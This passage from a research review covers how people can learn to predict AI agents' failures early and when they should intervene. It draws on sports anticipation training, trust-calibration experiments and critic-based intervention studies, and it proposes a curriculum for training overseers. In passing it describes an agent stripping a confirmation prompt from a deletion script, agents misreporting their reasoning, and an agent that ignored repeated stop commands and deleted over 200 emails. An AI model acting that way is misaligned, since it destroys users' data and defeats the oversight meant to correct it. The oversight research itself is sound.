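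The full-information group watched films that ran until 200 ms after the racket hit the shuttle. The progressive group watched the same films in week 1, but in week 2 its films stopped 160 and then 120 ms after contact. The cut-off then moved 40 ms earlier each week, reaching 80 ms before contact in week 7, and week 8 mixed four cut-offs. The third group kept playing as usual.

The students took a test before and after the eight weeks, with films of two players who had not appeared in training. Half of the shots went left and half right. The table shows how many percentage points each group gained.

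| Film stops | Progressive | Full information | Usual play | Progressive minus full information (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms before contact | 8.5 | 5.9 | 1.6 | 2.6 (−0.5 to 5.8) |
| 40 ms before contact | 8.1 | 3.0 | −0.1 | 5.1 (1.0 to 9.3) |
| At contact | 11.6 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 5.7 (2.2 to 9.2) |
| 40 ms after contact | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 (−0.7 to 3.5) |

The progressive group gained significantly more than the full-information group at 40 ms before contact and at contact. This doesn't show that the benefit was specific to those two moments, because the overall test for a difference between cut-offs was not significant (p = 0.185). A narrower comparison found a larger advantage at the first three cut-offs combined than at the last one (p = 0.018), but all three groups scored over 90% at the last cut-off, which left little room for a difference between them.

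If the students favoured neither side, d′ at contact rose from about 0.9 to 1.6 in the progressive group and from about 1.0 to 1.3 in the full-information group. The full-information group's accuracy did not improve significantly more than that of the students who had no film practice. People who can already see a shot's flight when they predict it may have little reason to study what comes before.

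At the first three cut-offs, the progressive group's correct answers also sped up by 70 to 80 ms more than the full-information group's. Gao and colleagues timed the answers from the end of the film, so this doesn't mean that the students decided that much earlier while watching.

The progressive group differed from the full-information group both because its cut-offs moved gradually and because it had more practice with early ones. A fourth group that practised with early cut-offs from the first day would have shown whether the gradual change matters. The researchers gave the last test two or three days after training ended and did not test anyone on a court.

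### Explaining the cues or letting people find them

A trainer can tell players what each cue means, point them towards it or leave them to discover it. *Can anticipatory skills be learned through implicit video-based perceptual training?* (Farrow and Abernethy, 2002) compared some of these methods in tennis. *Anticipation training for expert tennis players when facing a specific player* describes the four groups. One watched films of serves while an instructor explained how the server's movements related to the ball's direction. Another watched the same films but estimated the speed of each serve, so that any learning about direction would happen without explicit rules. A placebo group watched tennis without instruction, and a control group watched nothing. In the original analysis, only the group that estimated speed became significantly better at predicting direction.

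Jackson reanalysed the data in *Evaluating the evidence for implicit perceptual learning* (2003) and disagreed. The groups had differed before training, and the players who heard explanations had improved significantly. The placebo group had the largest average improvement across the four cut-offs up to the moment of impact. Jackson concluded that the study gave no evidence that learning without rules works better than explanation, or even than watching matches. The original researchers replied in *Implicit perceptual learning and the significance of chance comparisons* (2003). Regardless of their reply, a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another do not prove that the groups differ.

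Smeeton, Williams and colleagues (2005), in *The Relative Effectiveness of Various Instructional Approaches in Developing Anticipation Skill*, trained young tennis players by explicit instruction, guided discovery or unguided discovery. In guided discovery, the trainer directs the learner's attention to a useful area and leaves the learner to work out what it means. All three groups improved more than a control group, and the explicit-instruction and guided-discovery groups learned faster than the unguided group. But when the researchers made the players anxious, the explicit-instruction group's performance fell significantly compared with the other two.

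*The Role of Verbal Instruction and Visual Guidance in Training Pattern Recognition* gives the usual explanation that explicit instruction often takes the form of "if-then" rules, which people under pressure may start applying consciously instead of relying on practised judgement. Smeeton and colleagues recommend guided discovery because it is quick and resilient. It is a reasonable default, but their groups had only seven to ten players each. *Effects of video-based training on anticipation and decision-making in football players* concludes that training works with or without explicit rules, and Zhu and colleagues cite direct comparisons that found no significant difference between the two.

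Explanation seems to help less without practice. Williams, Smeeton and colleagues found that tennis players improved when a coach pointed out the cues on court and gave them practice and feedback. A group that received only technical instruction did not improve. Players who practised by watching did about as well as those who also moved to return the serve.

Trainers can also add pressure to practice. In *The effects of high- and low-anxiety training on the anticipation judgements*, elite badminton players practised under high or low anxiety, and the trained players became more accurate on court than the controls. Similarly, an overseer with seconds to decide whether to halt a deletion might benefit from practising against a clock.

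Researchers know less about how long any of these gains last. Zhu and colleagues reviewed 22 studies, only seven of which retested people later. According to Jackson, the tennis players kept whatever they had gained for 32 days. In a trial with Australian Rules footballers, film played at one and a half times normal speed produced better results after ten weeks than film at normal speed. But novice drivers who did a single prediction exercise lost much of what they had gained within a week.

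### Teaching people how a robot chooses

People overseeing a machine might foresee its mistakes more easily if they first learned how it normally behaves. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tested ways of teaching people a robot's policy, the rules for what it does in each situation. Participants learned about two simulated robots that moved around small grids. One was a taxi that had to deliver a package. It lost a point for every action and received an unknown penalty for driving through mud, which appeared on screen only as yellow squares.

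A learner can narrow down the penalty for mud by watching the taxi. If the taxi takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, the penalty is at least two points. If it drives through another patch to save four steps, the penalty is at most four. A learner who has worked out the penalty can predict the taxi's route on a grid they have never seen.

Everyone watched the same demonstrations, answered questions about the same new grids and saw the right route after a wrong answer. The 14 people in the control group only predicted the route. Another 13 also explained their prediction. The remaining 12 saw an incorrect route based on earlier learners' common mistakes, and had to say what was wrong with it before giving and explaining the right one. Mathematics teachers use a similar exercise, in which pupils correct a worked solution that contains an error.

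The groups did not differ significantly on a test immediately afterwards, either in the number of correct routes (p = 0.53) or in regret, the number of points a predicted route would lose compared with the robot's best one (p = 0.70). There was also no significant difference among the 30 people who returned a day or so later. The control group gave fewer correct routes than before and the other two groups gave more, which Narayan takes as a sign that explaining improves retention, but these changes did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.59). Five of the 13 people in the self-explanation group had dropped out by then, compared with two from each of the other groups. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40 people per group.

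People who explained their answers in terms of costs and trade-offs generally predicted better than those who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the robot's goal, though they may have been better at the task to begin with. The robots always took the best route, so the experiment taught people to predict competent behaviour. Participants corrected other learners' errors, not the robot's.

### Learning when an AI system will be wrong

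Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn from feedback when an AI system is wrong. Their 200 participants watched moving dots for a second, saw which colour the AI judged more numerous and how confident it was, and said whether it was right. They found out at once. The researchers had made the numbers of dots equal and the AI right half the time, so only the stated confidence could help. Each participant made 50 judgements under one of four conditions:

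| The AI's stated confidence | Correct in the first ten trials | Correct in the last ten |
|---|---|---|
| Neither too high nor too low overall | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant it was probably wrong | 42% | 69% |

In the first condition, people learned to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, rather than just trusting it more or less. They accepted more of the right answers (90%, up from 72%) and fewer of the wrong ones (18%, down from 48%), which raises d′, a measure of how well they distinguished the two, from about 0.6 to 2.2. The reversed signal was harder, and 44% of participants in that condition still scored 60% or lower in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions.

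Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple rule. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is a person's estimate of the chance that it is right, then

log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c / (1 − c)],

where b is the person's general trust and w is how much weight they give to the confidence. When they learn the outcome g (1 for right, 0 for wrong), their error is g − v. They change b in proportion to that error, and w in proportion to the error times log[c / (1 − c)].

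The typical participant began with b at 0.60 and w at 0.69, so an AI that was 90% confident seemed 89% likely to be right. If the AI turns out to be wrong and the person adjusts by a tenth of each quantity, b falls to 0.51 and w to 0.49. The next time the AI is 90% confident, the person puts its chance of being right at 83%. The person can't make this adjustment without finding out whether the AI was right.

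The signal in this experiment was far stronger than any researchers have found in a capable agent's first steps. A perfect judge would have been right 97% of the time. Participants also knew where to look, because the screen showed a single number.

People learn less when the explanations they train on are sometimes wrong. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants practised predicting an AI's decisions over 20 trials, and each time they received feedback and an explanation of the AI's reasoning. The group whose explanations were all correct was doing better than chance by the seventh trial. When the explanations were 85%, 70% or 55% correct, average accuracy never rose clearly above chance during training. Agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own reasoning, so training that relies on those accounts might teach people very little.

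Trainers can also tell people directly where a system tends to fail. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then taught the participants about the model's strengths and weaknesses and repeated the questions. Eighteen of the 20 became better at anticipating its errors, and the average gain was 0.88 standard deviations.

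The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Participants seem to have applied some of the descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't fit. An earlier study that used the same descriptions had found no improvement in people's final answers. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone can recognise that the model will fail without knowing the right answer.

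They use two measures to decide which failure patterns are worth teaching:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern / all errors

error ratio = errors that fit the pattern / correct answers that fit it.

In the earlier example of 100 runs, a cue appeared in 12 of the 20 failures and 16 of the 80 successes. Its coverage is 60% (12/20) and its error ratio is 0.75 (12/16), which is also the odds of failure once the cue has appeared. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school mathematics problem with an error ratio of at least 0.5. They found five for GPT-3.5-turbo, covering 38% of its errors, but one for the more capable GPT-4o, covering 11%. Trainers may have fewer simple patterns to teach as models improve. These patterns are base rates for types of question and don't draw on anything seen during a particular run.

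Working with a system may teach some of this without a separate lesson. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), novices trained to diagnose cancer with or without AI advice. Those who had trained with it later went against correct advice less often. The results for wrong advice varied with how sure the AI had to be before the researchers counted its output as a diagnosis of cancer. At a threshold of 95%, novices who had trained with AI overruled wrong advice more often than the others, but at another threshold the two groups did not differ.

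### A proposed curriculum for agent records

Nobody has yet tested the following proposal. It adapts the cut-off film to agents' records and assumes a single agent that the learner will later oversee.

The trainer first collects tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and pairs a successful run of each with a failed one. If between 22% and 41% of tasks have both outcomes, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found, 500 tasks would supply 110 to 205 pairs. The trainer should choose the runs at random so that learners see harmless mistakes in the successful ones. Twelve half-hour sessions with ten pairs each would use 120 tasks. That is far fewer judgements than the 800 in the badminton trial, because reading a record takes longer than watching a serve.

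One pair might be the shop's run and its sister run, in which the agent makes the same guess about "orders_copy" but later checks the server's address. The learner reads the owner's request and then sees both runs side by side up to step 7, where one agent has just removed the "are you sure?" prompt from its deletion script and the other is repairing the report. The learner says which run will fail and how sure they are. The trainer then asks what each agent has assumed without checking, and lets the learner revise the answer. Finally, the learner sees both endings and reads the remaining steps to find where the runs diverged.

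Later sessions cut the runs off earlier. At step 6 of this pair, one agent is previewing a deletion while the other is looking up the address. At step 5 the two runs may still be identical, in which case the learner should answer 50%, and marking that answer wrong would teach them to see differences that aren't there. To avoid this, the trainer could restart the agent about 20 times from each cut-off and compare how often it succeeds, as Shen and colleagues did on a larger scale. A cut-off where the two runs have about the same chance of success is useful only for teaching people to say they can't tell.

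Learners can't discover every cue this way. If a cue appears in 60% of failures and 20% of successes, someone who kept perfect count would need about 20 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Repeating the same cycle of actions appeared in 44.5% of failed coding runs and 33.6% of successful ones, so by the same calculation they would need about 310 of each. The trainer should either tell learners about such a weak cue, including how often it appears in successful runs, or leave it out.

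In the last few sessions, learners judge single runs, because that is what an overseer has to do. Each learner sees only one run from a pair, since knowing that one failed would give away the other's outcome. The trainer states how often the agent fails and mixes the runs in that proportion. At every step, the learner estimates the risk and says separately whether they would stop the run.

| Part of the curriculum | Evidence behind it | Main doubt |
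|---|---|---|
| Pairs from the same task, stopped after the same number of steps | Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues showed that task difficulty and run length can pass for foresight | The evidence comes from programs, not people |
| Ending revealed after each judgement | Müller and colleagues; Li and Steyvers | Both studied clearer cues than an agent's early steps offer |
| Cut-offs that move earlier | Gao and colleagues | The gain may come from practising early cut-offs in any order |
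| A question that directs attention | Smeeton and colleagues | Seven to ten players per group |
| Explaining where the failed run went wrong | Narayan | No significant benefit |
| The task's requirements always in view | Zhao and colleagues found that a language model recognised more failures with them | Not tested on people |
| Realistic failure rate in the last sessions | Mann and colleagues found that goalkeepers learn the odds from practice and can be misled by them | The rate may change when a developer updates the agent |
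| Risk estimate separate from the decision to stop | People watching the robot in *Mirror Eyes* seemed to suspect an error before they spoke | Two answers at each step slow the reader down |

A trial of the curriculum would need a comparison group that reads the same runs for the same time and is told the same endings, but always with a late cut-off. A third group, which the badminton trial lacked, should practise early cut-offs from the start. Everyone would be tested on new tasks right after training and again at least a month later. If untrained readers picked the failing run from a pair 54% of the time and trained readers 60%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 1,060 judgements per group, or 24 people judging about 45 pairs each. Differences between readers would raise that number.

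## Whether the skill carries over to a different agent

The proposed curriculum prepares an overseer for one agent, but the developer may update that agent or the overseer's employer may replace it. The value of the training then depends on transfer, the use of a skill on people, tasks or agents other than those it was learned on. An overseer who learned from the shop's coding agent might next have to judge:

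- new runs by the same agent
- runs by its next version, or by another company's coding agent
- a different kind of work, such as a robot packing the shop's parcels.

A test that uses the training agent on new tasks of the same kind measures only whether the skill carries over to new runs.

### What could carry over

In 1901, the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that a skill transfers to the extent that two tasks share identical elements. Roca and Williams, in *Does Decision Making Transfer across Similar and Dissimilar Sports?*, give the example of football and basketball, which both require players to interpret the movements of teammates and opponents. By this theory, if an overseer has learned to check which database a coding agent is using, that skill should carry over to another coding agent but help little with a parcel robot.

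A rival theory holds that people transfer a skill by understanding the principle behind it. An overseer who understands that an agent shouldn't take irreversible actions based on a guess could apply that principle to the robot too. If this theory is right, transfer should depend more on how well someone understands the first task than on how closely the second resembles it. A more pessimistic view, the specificity hypothesis, holds that what people learn in one task doesn't transfer to others.

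### New opponents and new sports

In sport, the closest equivalent to a new agent on familiar tasks is an unfamiliar opponent. The students in the badminton trial got better at anticipating two players who were not in their training films, so some of what they learned carried over to new players.

*Visual-perceptual training with acquisition of the observed motor pattern* (2019) reports a direct test of this in cricket, with 39 club batters randomly assigned to three equal groups. One group trained with cut-off films of a fast bowler, another did the same training and also practised the bowler's action, and a control group did neither. Both trained groups improved equally on the test with the original bowler. But according to *Learning and transfer of visual anticipation in skilled cricket batsmen* (2018), the thesis that reports this work, only the batters who had practised bowling did better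 against different bowlers. Overseers might also transfer more of their skill to a different agent if they did some of the agent's tasks themselves, though nobody has tried this.

Experienced players can cope with a change of opponent without special training, but they cope better with some opponents than others. Müller, Fadde and Harbaugh (2017), in *Adaptability of expert visual anticipation in baseball batting*, showed 125 professional batters match footage of two pitchers. The batters predicted both pitchers' pitches better than chance, but did worse with the left-hander. Because the experiment used only one left-hander and one right-hander, the difference could be due to left-handedness or to that pitcher's personal style. Similarly, drivers predicted hazards better on roads in their own country than in unfamiliar surroundings.

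Skill is harder to carry over to another sport. Smeeton, Ward and Williams (2004), in *Do pattern recognition skills transfer across sports?*, showed footballers, hockey players and volleyball players clips from all three sports, then asked them to pick out the clips they had already seen from a set that included new ones. The skilled footballers and hockey players were faster than the skilled volleyball players on clips of organised football and hockey play, which suggests that skill transferred between those two sports. The volleyball players had no advantage even on volleyball clips. The experiment tested memory for patterns, and a player may remember a pattern without being able to predict what will happen next.

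*Transfer of expert visual anticipation to a similar domain* (Moore and Müller, 2014) tested whether baseball batters' skill at anticipating pitches carries over to cricket. Expert and near-expert batters both beat novices at predicting pitches from the pitcher's movements. When they watched a cricket bowler instead, only the experts could use the bowler's movements before release. The near-experts, like the novices, had to see the ball in flight. The elements that the two sports share don't alone explain this result, because they were the same for both groups.

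Even experts can't always carry their skill at anticipation over to a different domain. In *Does expert perceptual anticipation transfer to a dissimilar domain?*, Müller, McLaren and colleagues found that rugby players who anticipated rugby moves well could not predict baseball pitches. But Simon Rosalie and colleagues found that expert karate athletes matched professional Australian footballers at anticipating the direction of hand passes and dodges, according to Curtin University's *Want to be a football star?*. Near-expert karate athletes matched their counterparts in taekwondo, a similar sport, but did not match the footballers. Karate and football both require reading a body moving at close range, which may have helped the experts. They may also have been unusually good at reading movement before they took up karate.

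### How much of the skill is general

To measure transfer, researchers need to compare people who have the training with people who don't. Roca and Williams showed 20 footballers attacking moves in three sports and asked what the player with the ball should do. Coaches awarded points for each answer. The footballers earned 85.2% of the points in football, 76.0% in basketball and 55.3% in tennis, although none had ever played the other two sports. They may have scored higher in basketball than in tennis because their football skill transferred, or the basketball clips might have been easier for anyone. Roca and Williams can't tell which, because they tested nobody without football experience.

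Andrew and Causer (2022), in *Does anticipation of penalty kicks in soccer transfer across similar and dissimilar sports?*, included the necessary comparison. They asked 216 sports students which of four corners a penalty kick would go to, stopping each film as the foot met the ball. The skilled students scored as follows, where guessing gives 25%:

| Main sport | Correct |
|---|---|
| Football | 45.9% |
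| Other invasion sports, such as rugby, netball and basketball | 31.7% |
| Other sports, such as athletics and badminton | 31.6% |

The footballers scored 14.3 points higher than the last group, while players of the sports most like football scored 0.1 points higher than that group. Those two groups had 23 and 37 people, so the true benefit of playing a similar sport could be as much as six points. The skill seems narrow even within football. The footballers were all outfield players, who rarely face penalties, and Andrew and Causer report that skilled goalkeepers had scored about 90% on the same clips.

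In an earlier experiment by Causer and Ford, players of other invasion sports did as well as footballers at choosing what to do in open play. Andrew and Causer suggest that open play gives people several seconds to watch a pattern develop, whereas predicting a penalty depends on brief movements specific to the kick. If overseeing works similarly, an overseer who switches to a different agent might still recognize when it is rushing, but might not recognize the small signs specific to that agent.

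Results from general mental tests also suggest that much of the skill is specific. *The role of domain-specific and domain-general cognitive functions and skills in sports* (Kalén, Bisagno and colleagues, 2022) combined 142 studies comparing competitive athletes at different levels.

| What the test measured | Advantage of higher-skilled athletes, in standard deviations | Chance that a random higher-skilled athlete outscores a lower-skilled one |
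|---|---|---|
| Decision-making skill, including anticipation | 0.77 | 71% |
| Higher functions, such as planning and self-control | 0.44 | 62% |
| Basic functions, such as reaction speed | 0.39 | 61% |

Tests also separated the athletes better when they showed scenes from the sport instead of arrows or shapes. These results don't measure transfer directly, and most of the studies tested athletes only once, so they can't show whether a mental ability caused success or came from practice. In a review of virtual-reality training, Müller and colleagues add that general visual exercises have failed to improve play on the field, which they attribute to the exercises not showing an opponent's movements. An employer who chose overseers by their reaction times, or trained them with attention games, would therefore have little reason to expect them to foresee an agent's failures better.

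### What people infer from seeing an AI system work

People form expectations about an AI system even without training. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task.

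For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They were more likely to change it after a mistake. A program that the researchers trained to imitate people's revisions predicted a 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. People's inferences could be badly wrong. For example, after seeing the model Llama-2 70B correctly identify which position one footballer was playing after a series of swaps, people became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, but it got that puzzle wrong.

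Vafa and colleagues then used their program to estimate how well people's expectations would match eight models. If people used a model whenever they thought it more likely than not to be right, the match was best for GPT-4, the most capable of the eight. If they required 99% confidence, the match was worst for GPT-4, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. But the scores at that setting differed little, ranging from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. These scores depend almost entirely on how much people doubted the wrong answers, and people's estimated confidence in those answers averaged a little over 60% for each model.

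These models are now old, but people may still reason about newer ones in the same ways. One habit is to assume that the same things are difficult for a machine as for a person, a finding that *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) attributes to a 2024 study by Dreyfuss and Raux. Another is to expect a system that is good at one thing to be good at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people kept expecting this even after seeing evidence against it. However, people can make some distinctions. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), a system gave confident wrong answers to either maths or trivia questions but not both, and users' trust in its answers to the two types diverged.

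Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how far expectations carry over between kinds of task. Their 240 participants used what appeared to be one AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. The researchers had scripted its answers, with a fixed accuracy for each task. For every 10 points higher that participants estimated the system's accuracy at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. This may have been reasonable, since participants couldn't have known that the accuracies were unrelated. But they also learned slowly, changing their estimates about half as much as Bayes' rule would require.

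The rule that Biswas and colleagues used as their standard treats a person's starting belief as a number of imagined past successes, a, and failures, b. After n real attempts with s successes, the estimated chance of success should be

(a + s) / (a + b + n).

Suppose an overseer believes that an agent succeeds 80% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had seen eight successes and two failures. The developer then updates the agent, and it succeeds in only four of its next ten runs. The overseer's estimate should fall to (8 + 4)/(10 + 10), or 60%, but someone who adjusts half as much as they should would still say 70%. The overseer would do better to hold the old belief less firmly once they hear of the update. If they gave it the weight of only two runs (1.6 successes and 0.4 failures), the same ten new runs would lower the estimate to 47%.

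People also carry opinions from one system to another. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports that, in an experiment with 720 people, one chatbot assistant's immoral act lowered people's moral opinion of chatbot assistants in general. This general distrust would make an overseer more willing to warn about every agent. It would change their criterion without improving d′, because it wouldn't help them tell a failing run from a successful one.

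### When an update moves the mistakes

An overseer's knowledge of an agent can become harmful even when the agent improves. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes an experiment in which people decided whether to follow an AI system's advice and could learn where it went wrong, for instance that it was always wrong about blue squares. The researchers then replaced it with a more accurate system. If the new system made no new kinds of mistake (for instance, if it was now wrong only about small blue squares), people and system together did better than before. If it was wrong about something else, they did worse than they would have without the update, because people had to relearn when to distrust it. Their results then stabilised again.

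*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) defines a new mistake as a case that the old system got right and the updated one gets wrong. An update's compatibility can then be written as

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right.

Suppose an agent reliably solves 70 of a company's 100 routine tasks and fails the other 30. The overseer has learned which 30 they are and watches only those. Two possible updates each solve 80 tasks:

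| | Old agent | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures among the 30 watched tasks | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Failures among the 70 unwatched tasks | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Compatibility | – | 70/70 = 1 | 60/70 = 0.86 |

The incompatible update cuts failures from 30 to 20, but ten of those 20 now occur in cases nobody checks. Developers can train a new version to avoid such mistakes by penalizing them, though a heavier penalty tends to reduce its overall accuracy.

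Real agents make this harder, because they often solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A single failure on a task that the old version usually solved may be bad luck rather than a new weakness. The rule about the blue squares was also simple, so people could relearn it quickly. Both the experiment and the example concern base rates, but an update could also change the cues within a run, for instance if the new version stopped labeling its guesses.

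### Which warning signs agents share

Studies that cover several agents suggest that knowing which tasks are hard carries over to a new agent better than knowing the signs of a failing run. EarlyEval was trained on some agents' attempts and predicted other agents' results well, but early in a run it could not tell Qwen3-Coder's failing attempts at a task from its successful ones. It had probably learned mainly which tasks are hard. An overseer's list of difficult tasks might therefore remain partly useful when the agent changes, though the new agent may make new mistakes.

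Several warning signs depend on the agent. Repeated actions were a good warning sign in one phone agent, but in stronger agents they could be harmless scrolling. The extra length of failed coding runs also varied widely between agents, so an overseer who had learned how long is too long for one agent would need a new threshold for another. Some models don't show their reasoning, so any cues in it are unavailable. Early signals also tend to be weaker in stronger agents, so an overseer might do worse with a new, stronger agent even if the skill has transferred perfectly.

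Different agents may have more causes of failure in common than warning signs. Unverified assumptions were the most common cause across the seven models in the command-line study, though some models may make them much more often than others. With any agent, an overseer could usefully ask what it has assumed and whether it has checked those assumptions.

The overseer has to know the work to answer that question. The shop's owner could have recognised "orders_copy" as the live database whichever agent had opened it. This fits *Looks Fine to Me*, where programming skill seemed to matter more than experience with AI agents. Knowledge of the task is therefore the part of the skill most likely to carry over to a different agent, though it is also the least likely to help with a different kind of work.

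### How often overseers would need retraining

The skill most plausibly carries over to new runs of the same agent, because the tools, habits and failure rate stay the same. It is likely to carry over only partly to a new version or a rival agent, as cricketers' skill did when they faced different bowlers. Transfer to a different kind of task has the least support, since even experience in a similar sport gave players no detectable help with penalty kicks, and the karate result seems to require a very high level of expertise. Nobody has tested any of these three kinds of transfer with people reading agents' records.

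If this ranking is right, a change in the agent is a better reason to retrain overseers than a scheduled date. An overseer's employer could first check whether the new version's failure rate differs from the old one's. If the old version failed 20% of its runs and the new one fails 40%, about 36 runs of the new version would give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise to 30% would take about 137 runs.

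Checking the cues takes longer. Even a cue as strong as the one in the earlier example has to be checked against about 20 failed and 20 successful runs, and an agent that fails one run in five needs about 100 runs to produce 20 failures. The employer can generate these runs automatically and have a program count simple cues, but someone has to read the records to judge whether an assumption was reasonable. Until the old cues have been checked on the new version, overseers should treat them as unproven for it.

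Some refresher training would be necessary even if the agent never changed, because people forget, as the novice drivers did after a single exercise.

How much training overseers need depends on how much of the skill carries over to a new version of the agent. The proposed curriculum takes six hours. If the developer released a new version every month and none of the skill carried over, each overseer would need 72 hours of training a year and would start every month with a skill that no longer worked. If most of it carried over, an hour studying the new version's failures might be enough.

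## When a correct forecast leads to a useful intervention

An overseer who can tell that a run will fail still has to decide whether to stop it. Stopping a failing run may save the shop's orders, but stopping a run that would have succeeded wastes time and can make it fail. The fifth premise, that acting on the warning helps, therefore depends on the size of this benefit and this harm, as well as on how often the overseer is right.

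### When a warning justifies stepping in

Let p be the chance that a run will fail if nobody interferes. If it would have failed, stepping in gains B, the harm avoided minus the trouble of avoiding it. If it would have succeeded, stepping in costs C, which covers the delay and any damage the interruption does. The average gain from stepping in is

pB − (1 − p)C.

This is above zero when p(B + C) is greater than C, so the overseer should step in when

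p > C / (B + C).

Suppose that 10 of 100 runs will fail, and that an overseer catches 70% of the failures and raises false alarms on 20% of the successes. The overseer warns about seven failing runs and 18 successful ones, so 28% of the alarms are right. Let B be the benefit of intervening in a run that would have failed, and C the harm of intervening in one that would have succeeded. If B is three times C, acting on the alarms is worthwhile when more than 25% of them are right, and acting on all of them gains 7 × 3C − 18C = 3C. If B equals C, the threshold is 50%, and acting on the same alarms loses 11C. With this overseer, B must be more than 18/7, or about 2.6, times C for acting on the alarms to be worthwhile.

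If B is large enough, the overseer might as well step in on every run without forecasting anything. Three of the 75 runs without an alarm also fail, so stepping in on all 75 produces a net gain once B is more than 24 times C. The table compares this overseer with three others, using the equal-spread assumption from earlier to calculate the AUROCs. In the last column, B is nine times C, so stepping in on every run produces no net gain, the same as stepping in on none.

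| Overseer's AUROC | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Forecast affects the decision when B is | Gain if B = 9C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 2 of 10 | 18 of 90 | Never | 0 |
| 0.55 | 2.5 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 7 to 10 times C | 5C |
| 0.83 | 7 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 2.6 to 24 times C | 45C |
| 1 (perfect) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | Always | 90C |

Early predictors reach an AUROC of about 0.55 at best when they compare runs of the same task. An overseer who did no better would rarely have reason to act on a forecast.

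The shop's owner could step in without cancelling the run by asking the agent how it knows that "orders_copy" is a test copy. If the question takes a minute and losing the orders would mean ten hours of work, asking is worthwhile when the chance of losing them is above about 0.2%. The owner should therefore ask before any deletion from a database that nobody has identified, however well the run seems to be going.

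B also depends on whether the intervention works. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who saw an agent start to delete her emails and repeatedly told it to stop from her phone. It kept deleting them, and more than 200 were gone by the time she reached her computer and shut the agent down.

### How a good critic lowered success

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a system acts on accurate forecasts of failure. They trained a small language model, the critic, to predict failure from an agent's steps, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When the predicted risk exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's input. It could intervene up to three times per run.

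On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, even the best intervention for each model lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38.5% and Qwen-3-8B's from 57% to 54.7%. GLM-4.7's stayed at 70.3%. The only significant improvement came on simulated household tasks, where warnings raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

Vasudev and colleagues explain these results with two rates. The recovery rate r is the share of failing runs that the interventions rescue, and the disruption rate d is the share of successful runs that they ruin. If p is now the failure rate across all runs, then

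change in success rate = pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive when p > d/(r + d). This is the earlier rule with r in place of B and d in place of C, because each task counts the same whether the system rescues it or ruins it. In a pilot with 50 household tasks, p was 89%, r about 12% and d about 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points. The best method in the pilot gained 4.7, although the estimate of d rests on the few runs that had succeeded without help.

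Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, on runs that would otherwise have succeeded immediately. The agent would drop a correct answer and start searching unnecessarily, which set off more interventions. Most of the damage came from the interventions themselves, judging by one comparison on HotPotQA. Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57% of the time without interventions, 51% with the critic, and 49% when the system intervened equally often but at random.

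The AUROC of 0.94 pools runs from different tasks, so it may partly reflect differences in task difficulty. But better forecasts would have helped only a little. When the researchers counted only interventions on runs that would have failed, the success rate rose by 4 to 8 points. Giving the agent two attempts and always choosing the better one would have raised it by 7 to 11 points.

Besides undoing a step or giving a general warning, a person can give the agent specific information. The shop's owner could tell it which database was live, which it had no reliable way of guessing. But extra detail doesn't always help. When the researchers replaced the standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54%, still below the 57% it achieved without intervention. MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

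### Matching the action to the cause

The right response to an alarm also depends on why the agent is failing. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, distinguish three reasons a coding agent fails. If the task is too hard for most models, the overseer should stop the run or do the work themselves. If the model is weak, they should switch to a stronger one. Trying again makes sense only after a bad run, meaning an unlucky attempt at a task the agent can usually solve.

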